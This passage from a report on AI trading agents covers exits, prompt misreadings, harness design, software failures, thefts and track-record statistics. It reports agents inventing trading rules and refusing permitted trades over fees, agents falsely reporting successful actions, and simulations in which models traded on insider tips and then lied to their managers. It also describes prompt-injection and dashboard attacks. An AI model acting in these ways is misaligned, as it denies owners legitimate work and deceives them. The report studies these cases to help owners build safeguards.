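That reading probably overstates how good the agents' entries were. The median position in the group's August sample lasted about two hours, so some of these gains may have come after the agent had closed its position. Large moves are also common in volatile coins. If a price moves at random, its chance of being up 3 percent at some point in the next 24 hours is about 2(1 − Φ(3 / (σ√24))), where σ is the typical hourly move in percent and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaged over the six volatility bands in the table, this comes to about 42 percent. Random entries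 would therefore have reached a 3 percent gain about as often as the agents' entries did.

The agents still lost money on their exits, and the group found a simple remedy. When a position opens, the harness attaches two automatic orders: a stop that closes it after a 2 percent loss and a target that closes it after a 4 percent gain. If an agent puts up $500 to buy $5,000 of a coin at $100 with ten times leverage, the stop is at $98 and the target is at $104.

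| What the price does | The agent decides when to sell | Automatic stop and target |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to $90 | Loses $482 in a liquidation at about $90.40 | Loses $100 |
| Rises to $104, then falls to $99, where the agent sells | Loses $50 | Gains $200 |
| Dips to $98, then rises to $103, where the agent sells | Gains $150 | Loses $100 |

Fees take about $5.50 in every case. The automatic orders sometimes make the result worse, as in the third row, but on average they improved it by 39 basis points per position (range 21.3 to 56.5), or $19.50 on a $5,000 position. About 60 percent of the improvement came from the 205 liquidations, where the stop saved an average of 717 basis points each. Without the liquidations, the improvement was 16.6 basis points.

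Better exits did not make the agents reliably profitable. A price with no trend has a one in three chance of reaching a target 4 percent above before a stop 2 percent below, so the expected result is ⅓ × 4% − ⅔ × 2% = 0 before fees. Barton and colleagues tested 16 exit policies, and the best lost 9.5 basis points per position, with a range from a loss of 25.1 to a gain of 8.2. The 9.5-point loss is close to the fee of 11 basis points, as one would expect if the agents had stopped making costly exits but had no edge.

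The group calculated the 39 basis points from recorded prices, because each position closed only once and the alternative had to be estimated. Most of the trades were also paper trades. When prices fall fast, a real stop often fills below its set price, which would reduce the benefit, while Hyperliquid's earlier liquidations would increase it.

Automatic orders also have to reach the exchange to protect a position. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protection because the system had reached a limit on such orders. Barton and colleagues recommend combining the entry and its protection in a single order, so that neither can go through without the other.

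With the automatic exits in place, entries in volatile coins did about as well as entries in calm ones. Barton and colleagues conclude that the agents' sizing, not their choice of coins, explains their worse returns in the more volatile bands. But the stop and target don't change the size of a position, so the result is at least as much evidence that the agents' own exits caused the worse returns.

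An owner who buys shares outright should expect less from a stop-loss order, since there is no liquidation to avoid. When Wang told his agents to sell any holding that had fallen 8 percent, the effect on returns could not be distinguished from zero. This was weaker than an automatic order, because the agents were following a written instruction and made decisions only once every five trading days. They also tended to sell too soon rather than too late. The stocks they sold beat an S&P 500 fund by 0.32 percent over the next five days. In the 2020 crash, they cut their share in stocks from 69 percent at the market's peak to 14 percent at its low, and had only 42 percent in stocks by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

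### Misread prompts

Some errors arose before the agent had considered a trade, because the model misunderstood its prompt. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested DX Terminal Pro, its memecoin system, before launch. Over about three weeks, the team revised the prompt 24 times and compared versions on 3,000 recorded situations. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by what had driven each decision.

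| Misreading | Fix | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cite trading rules that do not exist | Remove legal-sounding wording, label past decisions as context, forbid invented rules | 57% of sales | 3% of sales |
| Agents refuse to trade because of fees | State the fee next to the coins' typical daily price moves | 32.5% of decisions not to trade | Under 10% |
| Agents treat soft numbers as commands | Replace percentages with comparisons | Highest activity setting trades less often (8.3%) than the middle one (10.7%) | Trading increases with each setting |
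| Agents sell a coin just before a payout to its holders | Explain the payout before the price crash | 42.9% of ether invested | 78.0% invested |

The agents invented rules with names such as "Hierarchy rule #2". One source of these rules was the record of the agent's past decisions, which the harness included in each prompt and the model treated as precedent. An agent that once sold for a made-up reason could then find support for that reason in its own history.

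The fee problem depended heavily on where the fee appeared in the prompt. When the sentence about the 2.3 percent fee was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned it in 3 percent of their reasoning. When the group moved the sentence to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74 percent. The order of sentences in a long mandate is therefore likely to matter.

The soft numbers were meant as rough guidance on how often an agent should sit out. The model treated them as quotas, so agents on the most active setting traded less than those on the middle one. It also treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target of exactly 33%. Some agents then bought or sold at every run to return to that target, and they would have paid a fee each time.

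The organizers compensated the holders of each coin they eliminated, so holding a crashing coin could earn more than selling it. The early prompt put the crash first, and in one test the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

These fixes made the agents follow their instructions better but did not necessarily make them profitable. Agents that stopped avoiding trades because of fees were then trading in a market where the median vault lost about half its stake. An agent that never traded because of the 2.3 percent fee would have kept its ether. The agents also continued to invent reasons in the live run. Barton and colleagues found invented reasons in 13.3 percent of trades at first and 6.1 percent three weeks later. Throughout, they found them in 41 to 54 percent of decisions not to trade.

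### The deleted strategy

One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the strategy's text three weeks later. Barton and colleagues count this as a memory failure. DXAP's agents keep notes between runs, and the strategy most likely survived in those notes after the owner removed it from the settings.

Most changes to the agents' notes were meant to shorten them, but 40 percent of those changes made the notes longer. Agents that wrote notes more often tended to earn less (a correlation of −0.2), although losing money may prompt an agent to write more.

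If an agent keeps notes based on an old mandate, it may keep following that mandate even after the owner responds to a loss by writing a more cautious one. DX Terminal Pro partly guarded against this with a line in the prompt stating that only the currently listed strategies were binding. It would be safer for the harness to delete or mark every note based on an old mandate as soon as the owner changes it.

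### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Barton and colleagues conclude that the harness determined the agents' behavior more than the model's reasoning did. Their best evidence is that behavior changed with the fee sentence and at the edge of the movers list, although the model stayed the same. Independent tests also show large effects from the harness. Wang reduced an agent's average share in stocks by 30 percentage points with one instruction to keep 30 percent in cash in uncertain or falling markets. In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for options trading, agents' average maximum drawdown roughly tripled when they could no longer see the state of their portfolio.

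But to show that the harness matters more than the model, a test has to vary both, and the group's live systems barely varied the model. Every agent in DX Terminal Pro used the same Qwen model, and 86 of the 91 agents active in DXAP on July 22 used a newer Qwen model. When nearly all agents in a system run the same model, the model cannot explain the differences between them, even if it matters a lot. The group's separate comparison of three models, two of them from Qwen, did not vary the harness.

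Alpha Arena ran different models in the same harness, and Nof1 found clear differences between them in position size and holding time. According to the website AI World, Qwen took the largest positions, while GPT-5 and Gemini took smaller ones. These differences are compatible with the DXAP result, because the owner's slider largely fixed the leverage in DXAP, while Alpha Arena let the model choose its position size.

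Qian and colleagues varied both the model and the agent's design, and also concluded that the design matters more, but their results are less clear. With one design trading Tesla shares, GPT-4.1 lost 38.7 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 21.9 percent, a difference so large that it is hard to attribute to anything but the model or luck. Another design produced exactly the same return with all five models on each of the four assets. Qian and colleagues credit the way it combines many sub-agents, but the identical returns may also mean that the models' answers did not affect the trades. Luck is a real possibility in such comparisons, since pairs of Wang's runs with the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

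In programming, where tests can check whether an answer is right, the evidence is mixed on whether the model or the harness matters more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2 percent of software problems with one harness and 38.8 percent with another. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Opus 4 in one harness raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 percent. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that the gap between harnesses shrank from 19.4 points to 0.9 over three generations of Claude, which favors the model. If something similar happens in trading, better models may make some of the prompt fixes unnecessary, though a sensible leverage limit would still be useful.

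Much of the remaining evidence for the group's claim is observational. In DX Terminal Pro, owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who simply asked the agent to pick winners, but they may also have known more about trading or chosen better settings. When sliders and written strategies conflicted, agents in DX Terminal Pro usually followed the sliders, while agents in DXAP often followed the written strategy over the frequency slider. Barton and colleagues attribute this difference to the harness, but the two systems also used different Qwen models.

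The paper trading in DXAP is less of a problem for this question than for the size of the losses. An agent given the same prompt will probably make the same choice whether or not the money is real, though its owner might choose more cautious settings when it is. The group's claim is therefore fairly well supported for behavior the harness directly controls, such as leverage and which coins an agent looks at. The evidence is much weaker for profit, because neither paper reports a harness change that made losing agents reliably profitable.

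## What can go wrong besides bad trades?

An owner can lose money even if the agent never makes a poor trading decision. Faulty software can send orders that nobody intended, and a thief can take over an agent or trick it into sending money. Both have happened with real money. An agent might also break the law and hide it from its owner, but the evidence for this comes from simulations.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

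One of the best-documented software failures in trading happened on August 1, 2012, when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it made a mistake installing new code. Knight was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

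Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

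In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to remove at the same time. Over several days, a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

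When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, every flagged order started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of $3.15 billion in others. While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too.

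Knight had several controls that could have caught the error, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Automatic emails about errors | Knight's system sent 97 that mentioned Power Peg before the market opened, but staff did not generally read them |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray trades | No software blocked new orders once the account exceeded the limit |
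| Screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to orders received before the opening, which included the 212 |

Enforcing the $2 million limit in software would have made the biggest difference. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router almost at once. The final loss was about 7 percent of those positions. At the same rate, $2 million of positions would have lost about $140,000. Knight already had a control of this kind in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

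The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could also have prevented the failure. But an enforced limit works even when the cause isn't an installation mistake. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

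Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. That rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. An agent that trades from its own blockchain wallet has no broker to block its orders, so its owner has to provide those limits.

Owners of AI agents also change their software often, by editing the mandate, adding a tool or moving to a new model. The DXAP agent that followed a deleted strategy for three weeks had a problem similar to Power Peg, because its owner thought the old instruction was gone. After any such change, an owner can lower the agent's order limits until it has traded normally for a while.

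### Missing protective orders

Software can also fail to place an order. Over 48 hours, DXAP's harness left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues report that once the system reached its quota for such orders, further ones failed with an error that retrying could not fix.

The paper does not report what the fault cost, and most DXAP accounts held only simulated money. It estimates that automatic exits improve results by 39 basis points per position, so lacking them on 24 positions of $5,000 each would lose about $470 on average. The actual loss could have been far larger in a sharp market fall, when several unprotected positions might be liquidated together.

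This kind of fault is easy to miss because the agent may report that everything worked. In one of the group's tests, 14.9 percent of tool calls failed but were reported as successful by the connection, with the error message inside an apparently normal reply. Some DXAP agents claimed to have earned funding payments, although the paper-trading system never made any. An owner should get balances and open orders from the exchange, not from the agent's messages.

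Besides combining each entry with its protection, the harness can check all open positions every minute or so and close any without a protective order. Knight had no similar control to compare the orders leaving its router with the orders that had entered it.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000. The agent's goal was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers soon created a memecoin named after the agent and sent 5 percent of the supply to its wallet. The agent began giving small amounts of the coin to people who asked for help on X.

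SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes a user who asked an agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send coins worth about $300 but sent its entire holding of about 53 million coins.

According to Pash, the cause was a crash that ended the session before the harness had saved the agent's recent memory. The crash happened because one tool's name exceeded a character limit. After a restart, the agent still had its personality and long-term notes, but its prompt no longer contained the fact that it already owned millions of coins. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, and treated the whole balance as the new purchase.

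Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* instead describes a thousandfold error, in which the agent sent 52,439,000 coins rather than the intended 52,439. Pash's account explains more, but he was responsible for the software. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. SolanaFloor values the coins at $441,000 and Finance Magnates at about $250,000, but both report that the recipient got only about $40,000 for them. The larger figures are the number of coins times the market price, which would have collapsed if anyone had tried to sell so many at once. Pash had also paid nothing for the coins, which were a gift.

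A $500 limit on each transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have blocked the gift under either explanation. The same limit written into the mandate might have failed, because the agent had misjudged how much it was sending. Pash had chosen to rely more on the agent's personality and motivations than on prohibitions. Saving the memory before a crash would fix the fault he identified, but a transfer limit would also protect against faults nobody has found yet.

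### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary on crypto markets. On March 18, 2025, it sent about 55 ether to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the attacker had gained access to the agent's control dashboard. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* adds that the attacker allegedly used the dashboard to queue two fraudulent prompts for the agent to transfer the ether.

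Accounts differ on whether the attacker also deceived the model. The Block suggests that a series of social media posts may have coaxed the agent into paying. The agent's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, denies that anyone manipulated the agent and calls the attack a "dashboard access hack". The Block published its report the same day, before there was any detailed technical explanation.

If 0rxbt is right, the instructions came through the channel the agent's own team used, so a model better at spotting suspicious posts would not have helped much. In response, the team paused the dashboard, switched servers and replaced its keys.

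Reports describe the affected account as a "simulation wallet" for building model portfolios, but it held real ether. Owners should check whether their test wallets hold money that someone could steal.

The best safeguard against both versions of the attack is a wallet that sends funds only to a list of approved addresses and requires a separate login to change the list. A trading agent has to buy and sell, but it rarely needs to send money to a stranger. With this safeguard, the attacker who got into AIXBT's dashboard could have made bad trades with the ether but not taken it directly.

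### Hostile text and false news

The harness puts the owner's mandate and outside text, such as web pages and social media replies, into the same prompt. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the outside text, and the model follows them as if they came from the owner. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites tests in which such attacks still worked against models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations.

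False outside text can also do damage, even if it contains no instructions. Wang and Saxena gave three recent models a stock position and one fake headline, and all three sold the entire position. The models also sold everything when shown the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Human investors believed that release too, so this is partly a weakness of anyone who trades on news.

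Agents may make crashes worse because so many of them use the same models and news feeds. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because the agents sold everything at almost the same time, each in a single order. The simulation included the trading pause that American exchanges apply when a large stock's price moves too far, but the headline never triggered it in 300 runs. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash.

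That result depends on how Wang and Saxena built the market, and their evidence includes no real crash of this kind. Still, it suggests that an owner should limit how much an agent can sell based on one report, for example to a fifth of a position per hour until a second source confirms the news. But the agent would then also be slow to sell when bad news is true.

Wang and Saxena checked the published code of seven academic trading systems and found that none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. None of the systems could place real orders as released, but anyone who builds a live agent from this code has to add these limits.

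### Stolen keys and malicious add-ons

An agent needs a credential to trade, such as a password-like key from an exchange or the private key of a crypto wallet. Anyone who copies it can send orders directly, bypassing the model and all the checks in the harness, so only limits enforced by the exchange, the broker or the wallet still apply. A key that permits trading but not withdrawals greatly reduces what a thief can take, although the thief could still lose the owner's money through bad trades.

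Add-ons, which give an agent extra tools, create two risks. An add-on's description goes into the agent's prompt, so whoever wrote it can put instructions there. The add-on's code may also run on the same computer as the agent, where it could read files, including any that hold keys. Two of the seven academic systems that Wang and Saxena examined run model-written code on the host computer without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). If an attacker gets hostile text into such a system, the damage may go well beyond one bad order.

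A safer design keeps the key in a separate program that accepts only orders within fixed limits. Neither the model nor an add-on can then read the key, and a hostile instruction can at worst produce an order that the limits allow.

### Insider trading in a simulated firm

The best-known evidence that a trading agent might break the law and lie about it comes from a 2023 experiment. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, now long outdated, play an investment manager at a fictional firm. It received a tip about an unannounced merger, which would be illegal to trade on. GPT-4 used the tip to buy shares, then left it out when reporting the trade to its manager. The researchers had put it under pressure to perform but had not told it to lie.

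In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested each model alone and in a team of three, where one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third decided on the trade and reported it. They used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure.

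| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed the tip in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, if it concealed the tip | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams broke the rule about twice as often as single agents, but those that broke it hid it at nearly the same rate. The roles may explain part of the gap in rule-breaking, because the information agent's job included passing on private signals as well as public ones. Instructions to act ethically did not reliably prevent the deception. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, teams with these instructions still traded on the tip and kept hiding it in 80 percent of runs.

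These rates are averages over deliberately harsh conditions, including instructions to be ruthless, so they are not forecasts for a retail account. Another language model judged whether each answer was deceptive. The seven models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Robinhood offers for its in-app agents.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on part of the same scenario. In this version the trade had already happened, and the test measured how strongly each model favored denying that it had received private information. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points stronger, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger, when the manager did not already know about the tip. This suggests that the models' answers depended partly on whether a lie could work.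 But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question, and for Qwen it nearly disappeared when the question was phrased negatively.

Shkolnikov also argues that the 2023 experiment does not show that GPT-4 had a deceptive goal of its own, since the researchers supplied the role, the objective and the pressure. This is a fair criticism of strong claims about the model's intentions. But an owner also supplies a role and an objective, and if the agent behaved the same way, the owner would still have an illegal trade and a false report, whatever the agent's intentions.

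The wording of the objective may also matter. When Shkolnikov told the models to maximize quarterly returns, they became more likely to conceal the tip, even in versions where concealing it would forfeit the profit. He treats this finding as exploratory, but it is still a reason for an owner to avoid a mandate that mentions only profit.

Current models may behave better on ordinary tasks. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on lawful trading tasks in a simulated market, and the only rule violations it detected were orders that traded against the agent's own orders. Those sessions did not include an insider tip, so they do not show what either model would do with one.

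Retraining can reduce the deception. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none about trading, then used smaller models trained for honesty to guide them further. The share of runs with an illegal trade and sustained deception fell from 31 to 6 percent for single agents and from 62 to 15 percent for teams. But most owners rent a model from its developer and cannot retrain it this way.

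Limits on order size would not stop an insider trade, because the trade can be small and look ordinary. A firm can instead list the companies it has confidential information about and have software block all trades in them. A private owner can keep the agent away from such information, for example by not connecting it to a work email account. To find out why an agent made a trade, an owner should read the harness's logs, which contain the text the model received, including any tip the agent later left out of its report.

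## When does a good record justify giving an agent more money?

A good record justifies more capital when luck, a rising market and hidden risk are all poor explanations for it. Hardly any AI agent has traded long enough to rule out even luck. An agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, a good result for a hedge fund, needs almost three years of daily returns to rule it out. DX Terminal Pro ran for 21 days, and the published data on DXAP cover 69 days.

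### How long the record has to be

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, derived a minimum track record length. This is the number of returns an owner needs before a Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen benchmark at a chosen level of confidence:

1 + [1 − skew × SR + ((kurtosis − 1) / 4) × SR²] × (z / (SR − SR*))²

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SR | The observed Sharpe ratio per return. For daily returns, this is the annual ratio divided by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days |
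| SR* | The benchmark ratio, in the same units. Zero tests for any edge at all |
| z | 1.645 for 95 percent confidence |
| Skew | The lopsidedness of the returns: zero for a normal distribution, negative if the extreme returns are mostly losses |
| Kurtosis | How common extreme returns are: 3 for a normal distribution, higher for fat tails |

An annual ratio of 1 equals a daily ratio of 0.063. If returns are normal and the benchmark is zero, the term in square brackets is 1.002 and the squared term is about 682, so the record has to cover 684 trading days, or 2.7 years. An annual ratio of 2 requires only 173 trading days, about a quarter as long, because the formula divides by the square of the ratio.

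*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the required length of a track record in years for many cases, all at 95 percent confidence. The last column of this selection assumes a skew of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

| Observed annual Sharpe ratio | Daily returns, benchmark 0 | Daily returns, benchmark 1 | Monthly returns, benchmark 0 | Monthly returns with fat tails, benchmark 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
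| 0.5 | 10.8 | n/a | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | n/a | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Occasional large losses make a record less informative. López de Prado describes a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns, but with strongly negative skew. If its returns were normally distributed, an investor could be 98 percent confident that the true ratio was above zero. With its actual returns, that confidence is 91 percent, and the fund would need a third year to pass 95 percent. Leveraged agents probably have negatively skewed returns too, since a few liquidations caused most of DXAP's gross losses.

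The choice of benchmark can matter more than anything else in the formula. In the Agent Market Arena test, the best agent trading Tesla had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 over two months. The agent would need a record of 19 trading days if the benchmark were zero, but about 13 years if the benchmark were 6.00, the ratio for holding Tesla shares.

For an agent that trades many assets, the owner can subtract the market's contribution from each return. The market-adjusted return is the agent's return above the risk-free rate, minus beta times the market's return above that rate, where beta measures how strongly the agent's returns move with the market. If the market rises 10 percent, an agent with a beta of 1.5 should gain 15 percent without any skill (ignoring the risk-free rate). DXAP's agents bet on rising prices in about 78 percent of their entries, so a rising market would have made them look more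 skilled than they were.

Passing the test at 95 percent confidence means that an agent with no edge would pass only 5 percent of the time, not that an agent that passes has a 95 percent chance of having an edge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have a true Sharpe ratio of 2, the rest have no edge, and the owner tests them all after 173 trading days. About 25 of the good agents and 48 of the others pass, so only about a third of the agents that pass have an edge. The other 25 good agents fail because their luck was below average. For good agents to pass 80 percent of the time, the owner would have to wait about 390 trading days.

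Professional records often fail such tests too. Of the 32 hedge fund indexes López de Prado examined, using 11 years of monthly returns, only nine had a Sharpe ratio above 0.5 with 95 percent confidence. *MinTrackRecord*, by Grivas and Mehrotra, provides a free function that an owner can use to run the calculation and see how many more returns a record needs to pass.

### The best of many agents

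The formula assumes that the owner chose the agent before seeing its results. An owner who runs 100 agents and then picks the winner needs a much higher benchmark, because the best of 100 lucky and unlucky records will look impressive even if none of the agents has an edge. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, gives the expected best ratio among N independent agents without skill:

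SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the agents' Sharpe ratios, Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 agents, the term in square brackets is 2.53. By chance alone, an annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√T, which is 1.41 for six months. The best of 100 unskilled agents should therefore show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.6 after six months.

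| Agents without skill | Best ratio after six months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction, which is to calculate the confidence that an agent's true ratio exceeds SR₀, the best ratio expected from luck alone among the agents tested, instead of zero. For the winner with a ratio of 3.6, confidence falls from 99 percent to about 50 percent. An agent with a ratio of 2 needs a record of 173 days if it is the only one the owner has tested, but about 4.4 years if it is the best of 100.

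Counting the agents correctly is hard. N should include every version the owner tried, including discarded prompts and settings. DXAP has five sliders with five positions each, which makes 3,125 possible settings. If an owner tested them all and none had an edge, about 156 would pass by chance at 95 percent confidence. But agents that share a model and a prompt tend to make the same trades, so 100 of them may amount to a few independent trials. One reasonable approach is to group agents whose daily returns move together and count the groups.

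A simpler correction is to multiply the p-value (the probability of a result at least this good without skill) by the number of candidates. In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) calculated a p-value of 0.00095 for Berkshire Hathaway, which they say they chose because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.475, which is no evidence of skill. An owner who picks an agent from a public leaderboard has the same selection problem, though this correction is too strict when the candidates' returns move together.

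### Do past winners keep winning?

If some agents in a population have an edge, the winners of one period should do better than average in the next. In DXAP they barely did. The rank correlation between periods was +0.018, with a p-value of 0.93.

This is weaker evidence against persistence than it appears. If Barton and colleagues used the standard test, those two numbers imply a sample of only about 25 agents, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.4. Their second test, on blocks of data, found a correlation of 0.07 with a p-value of 0.118. By the same reasoning, that test had about 500 observations, and the true correlation could be between −0.02 and +0.16. Even if it were 0.16, an agent that finished two standard deviations above average would be expected to finish only about a third of a standard deviation above average next time.

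Older trading algorithms show a similar pattern. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms, written by users of the online trading-strategy platform Quantopian, with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later results. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for algorithms that users had backtested more often, as one would expect if they kept adjusting the algorithms to fit past prices.

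Noise in the later results partly explains that low figure. If the algorithms' true annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, their variance would be 0.25. Luck over six months would add about 2 to the variance of the measured ratios, so even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only 0.25 / 2.25, or 11 percent, of the later variation. Some of the algorithms may well have had an edge, but the owner could not have identified them from the backtest's Sharpe ratio.

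### Same-day trades, start times and repeated checks

An agent that trades twenty times a day builds up evidence more slowly than it seems to, because trades from the same day are not independent. Barton and colleagues therefore count days instead of trades. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of trades, so after the 2.5-fold correction mentioned earlier, 1,000 DXAP trades contain about as much information as 160 independent ones.

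Small differences in timing can also affect which agent looks better. Barton and colleagues ran identical setups on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one comparison, the first run lost $88 while the second gained $21. In another, the results were +$17 and −$38, and in a third, +$9 and −$75. Groups of agents with the same prompt template ended about $3,500 apart. An owner comparing two agents can run a duplicate of one and disregard any difference between the agents that is no larger than the difference between the duplicates.

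Repeated testing also makes an agent more likely to pass by luck. As data came in, one of the group's p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Someone who stopped at the first value would have announced a discovery. If an owner tests an agent at 95 percent confidence every month for a year, an agent with no edge has roughly an 18 percent chance of passing at least once. If the tests never stop, it will eventually pass. The owner can avoid this by choosing the test date in advance and ignoring earlier results, except for losses that require stopping the agent.

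The same applies to the definition of success. Barton and colleagues tried 35 overlapping definitions of a signal and found one with a result statistically distinguishable from zero, which is what chance would produce. They also had to retract two claims that a certain group of agents was the only profitable one. When they checked which days each group had traded, they found that a group looked skilled if it had traded mostly on good days.

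An owner should also decide in advance which trades count toward the record. If it includes only closed positions, an agent can look profitable by selling its profitable positions and holding its losing ones. The record should also include open positions, valued at current prices.

### Passing a gate without skill

Many owners would use a simpler gate than a statistical test, such as giving an agent more money once it gains 10 percent and stopping it if it loses 5 percent first. An agent with no costs and no tendency to gain or lose has an expected profit of zero. If p is its chance of reaching the target first, then p × 10 − (1 − p) × 5 = 0, so p is one third. This result, known as gambler's ruin, means that about 30 of 90 agents without skill would pass.

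Larger positions bring the result sooner without changing these odds. If the account typically moves 2 percent a day, an agent without an edge reaches one of the limits in about 12 trading days on average. With positions twice as large, it takes about three. Costs reduce the chance of passing. If fees take 0.1 percent of the account each day, that chance falls to about 25 percent.

The gate also rejects many good agents. The table compares it with two alternatives, assuming an account that moves 2 percent a day and has no costs.

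| Gate | Agent without an edge passes | Agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 10% before losing 5% of the deposit | 33% | 55% |
| Gains 10% before falling 5% from its highest point | 14% | 24% |
| Has a Sharpe ratio of at least 2 after 173 trading days | 5% | 50% |

If 5 percent of agents are good, only about 8 percent of those that pass the first gate are good. The second gate's drawdown limit lets fewer agents through but is hardly any better at separating good agents from the rest. The third gate separates them much better because it takes longer. Letting a failed agent start again would undo much of the benefit of any of these gates. With three attempts, an agent without skill passes the first gate 70 percent of the time.

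The gambler's ruin calculation also shows how the loss limit affects a lucky pass. If the limit is L percent and the target is G percent, an agent without an edge can reach the target with probability L / (G + L). For a target of 10 percent:

| Largest loss the limits allow | Chance of gaining 10% first without an edge |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 91% |

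A loose loss limit therefore makes the profit target nearly useless as a test of the agent, while a very tight one stops many good agents after ordinary bad luck. The calculation also assumes that the limit holds. If the agent has sold options or holds a position through a sudden price jump, the account can fall from −3 percent to −40 percent before the owner's software can act.

*Gambling for Dollars* (Bernhardt and Nosal, 2013) models fund managers who know that investors will give them more money only if their returns exceed a cutoff. In the model, weaker managers choose strategies that maximize their chance of just clearing the cutoff but bring disastrous losses if they fail. Bernhardt and Nosal suggest this as a reason why hedge funds report many small gains, few modest losses and unusually many extreme losses.

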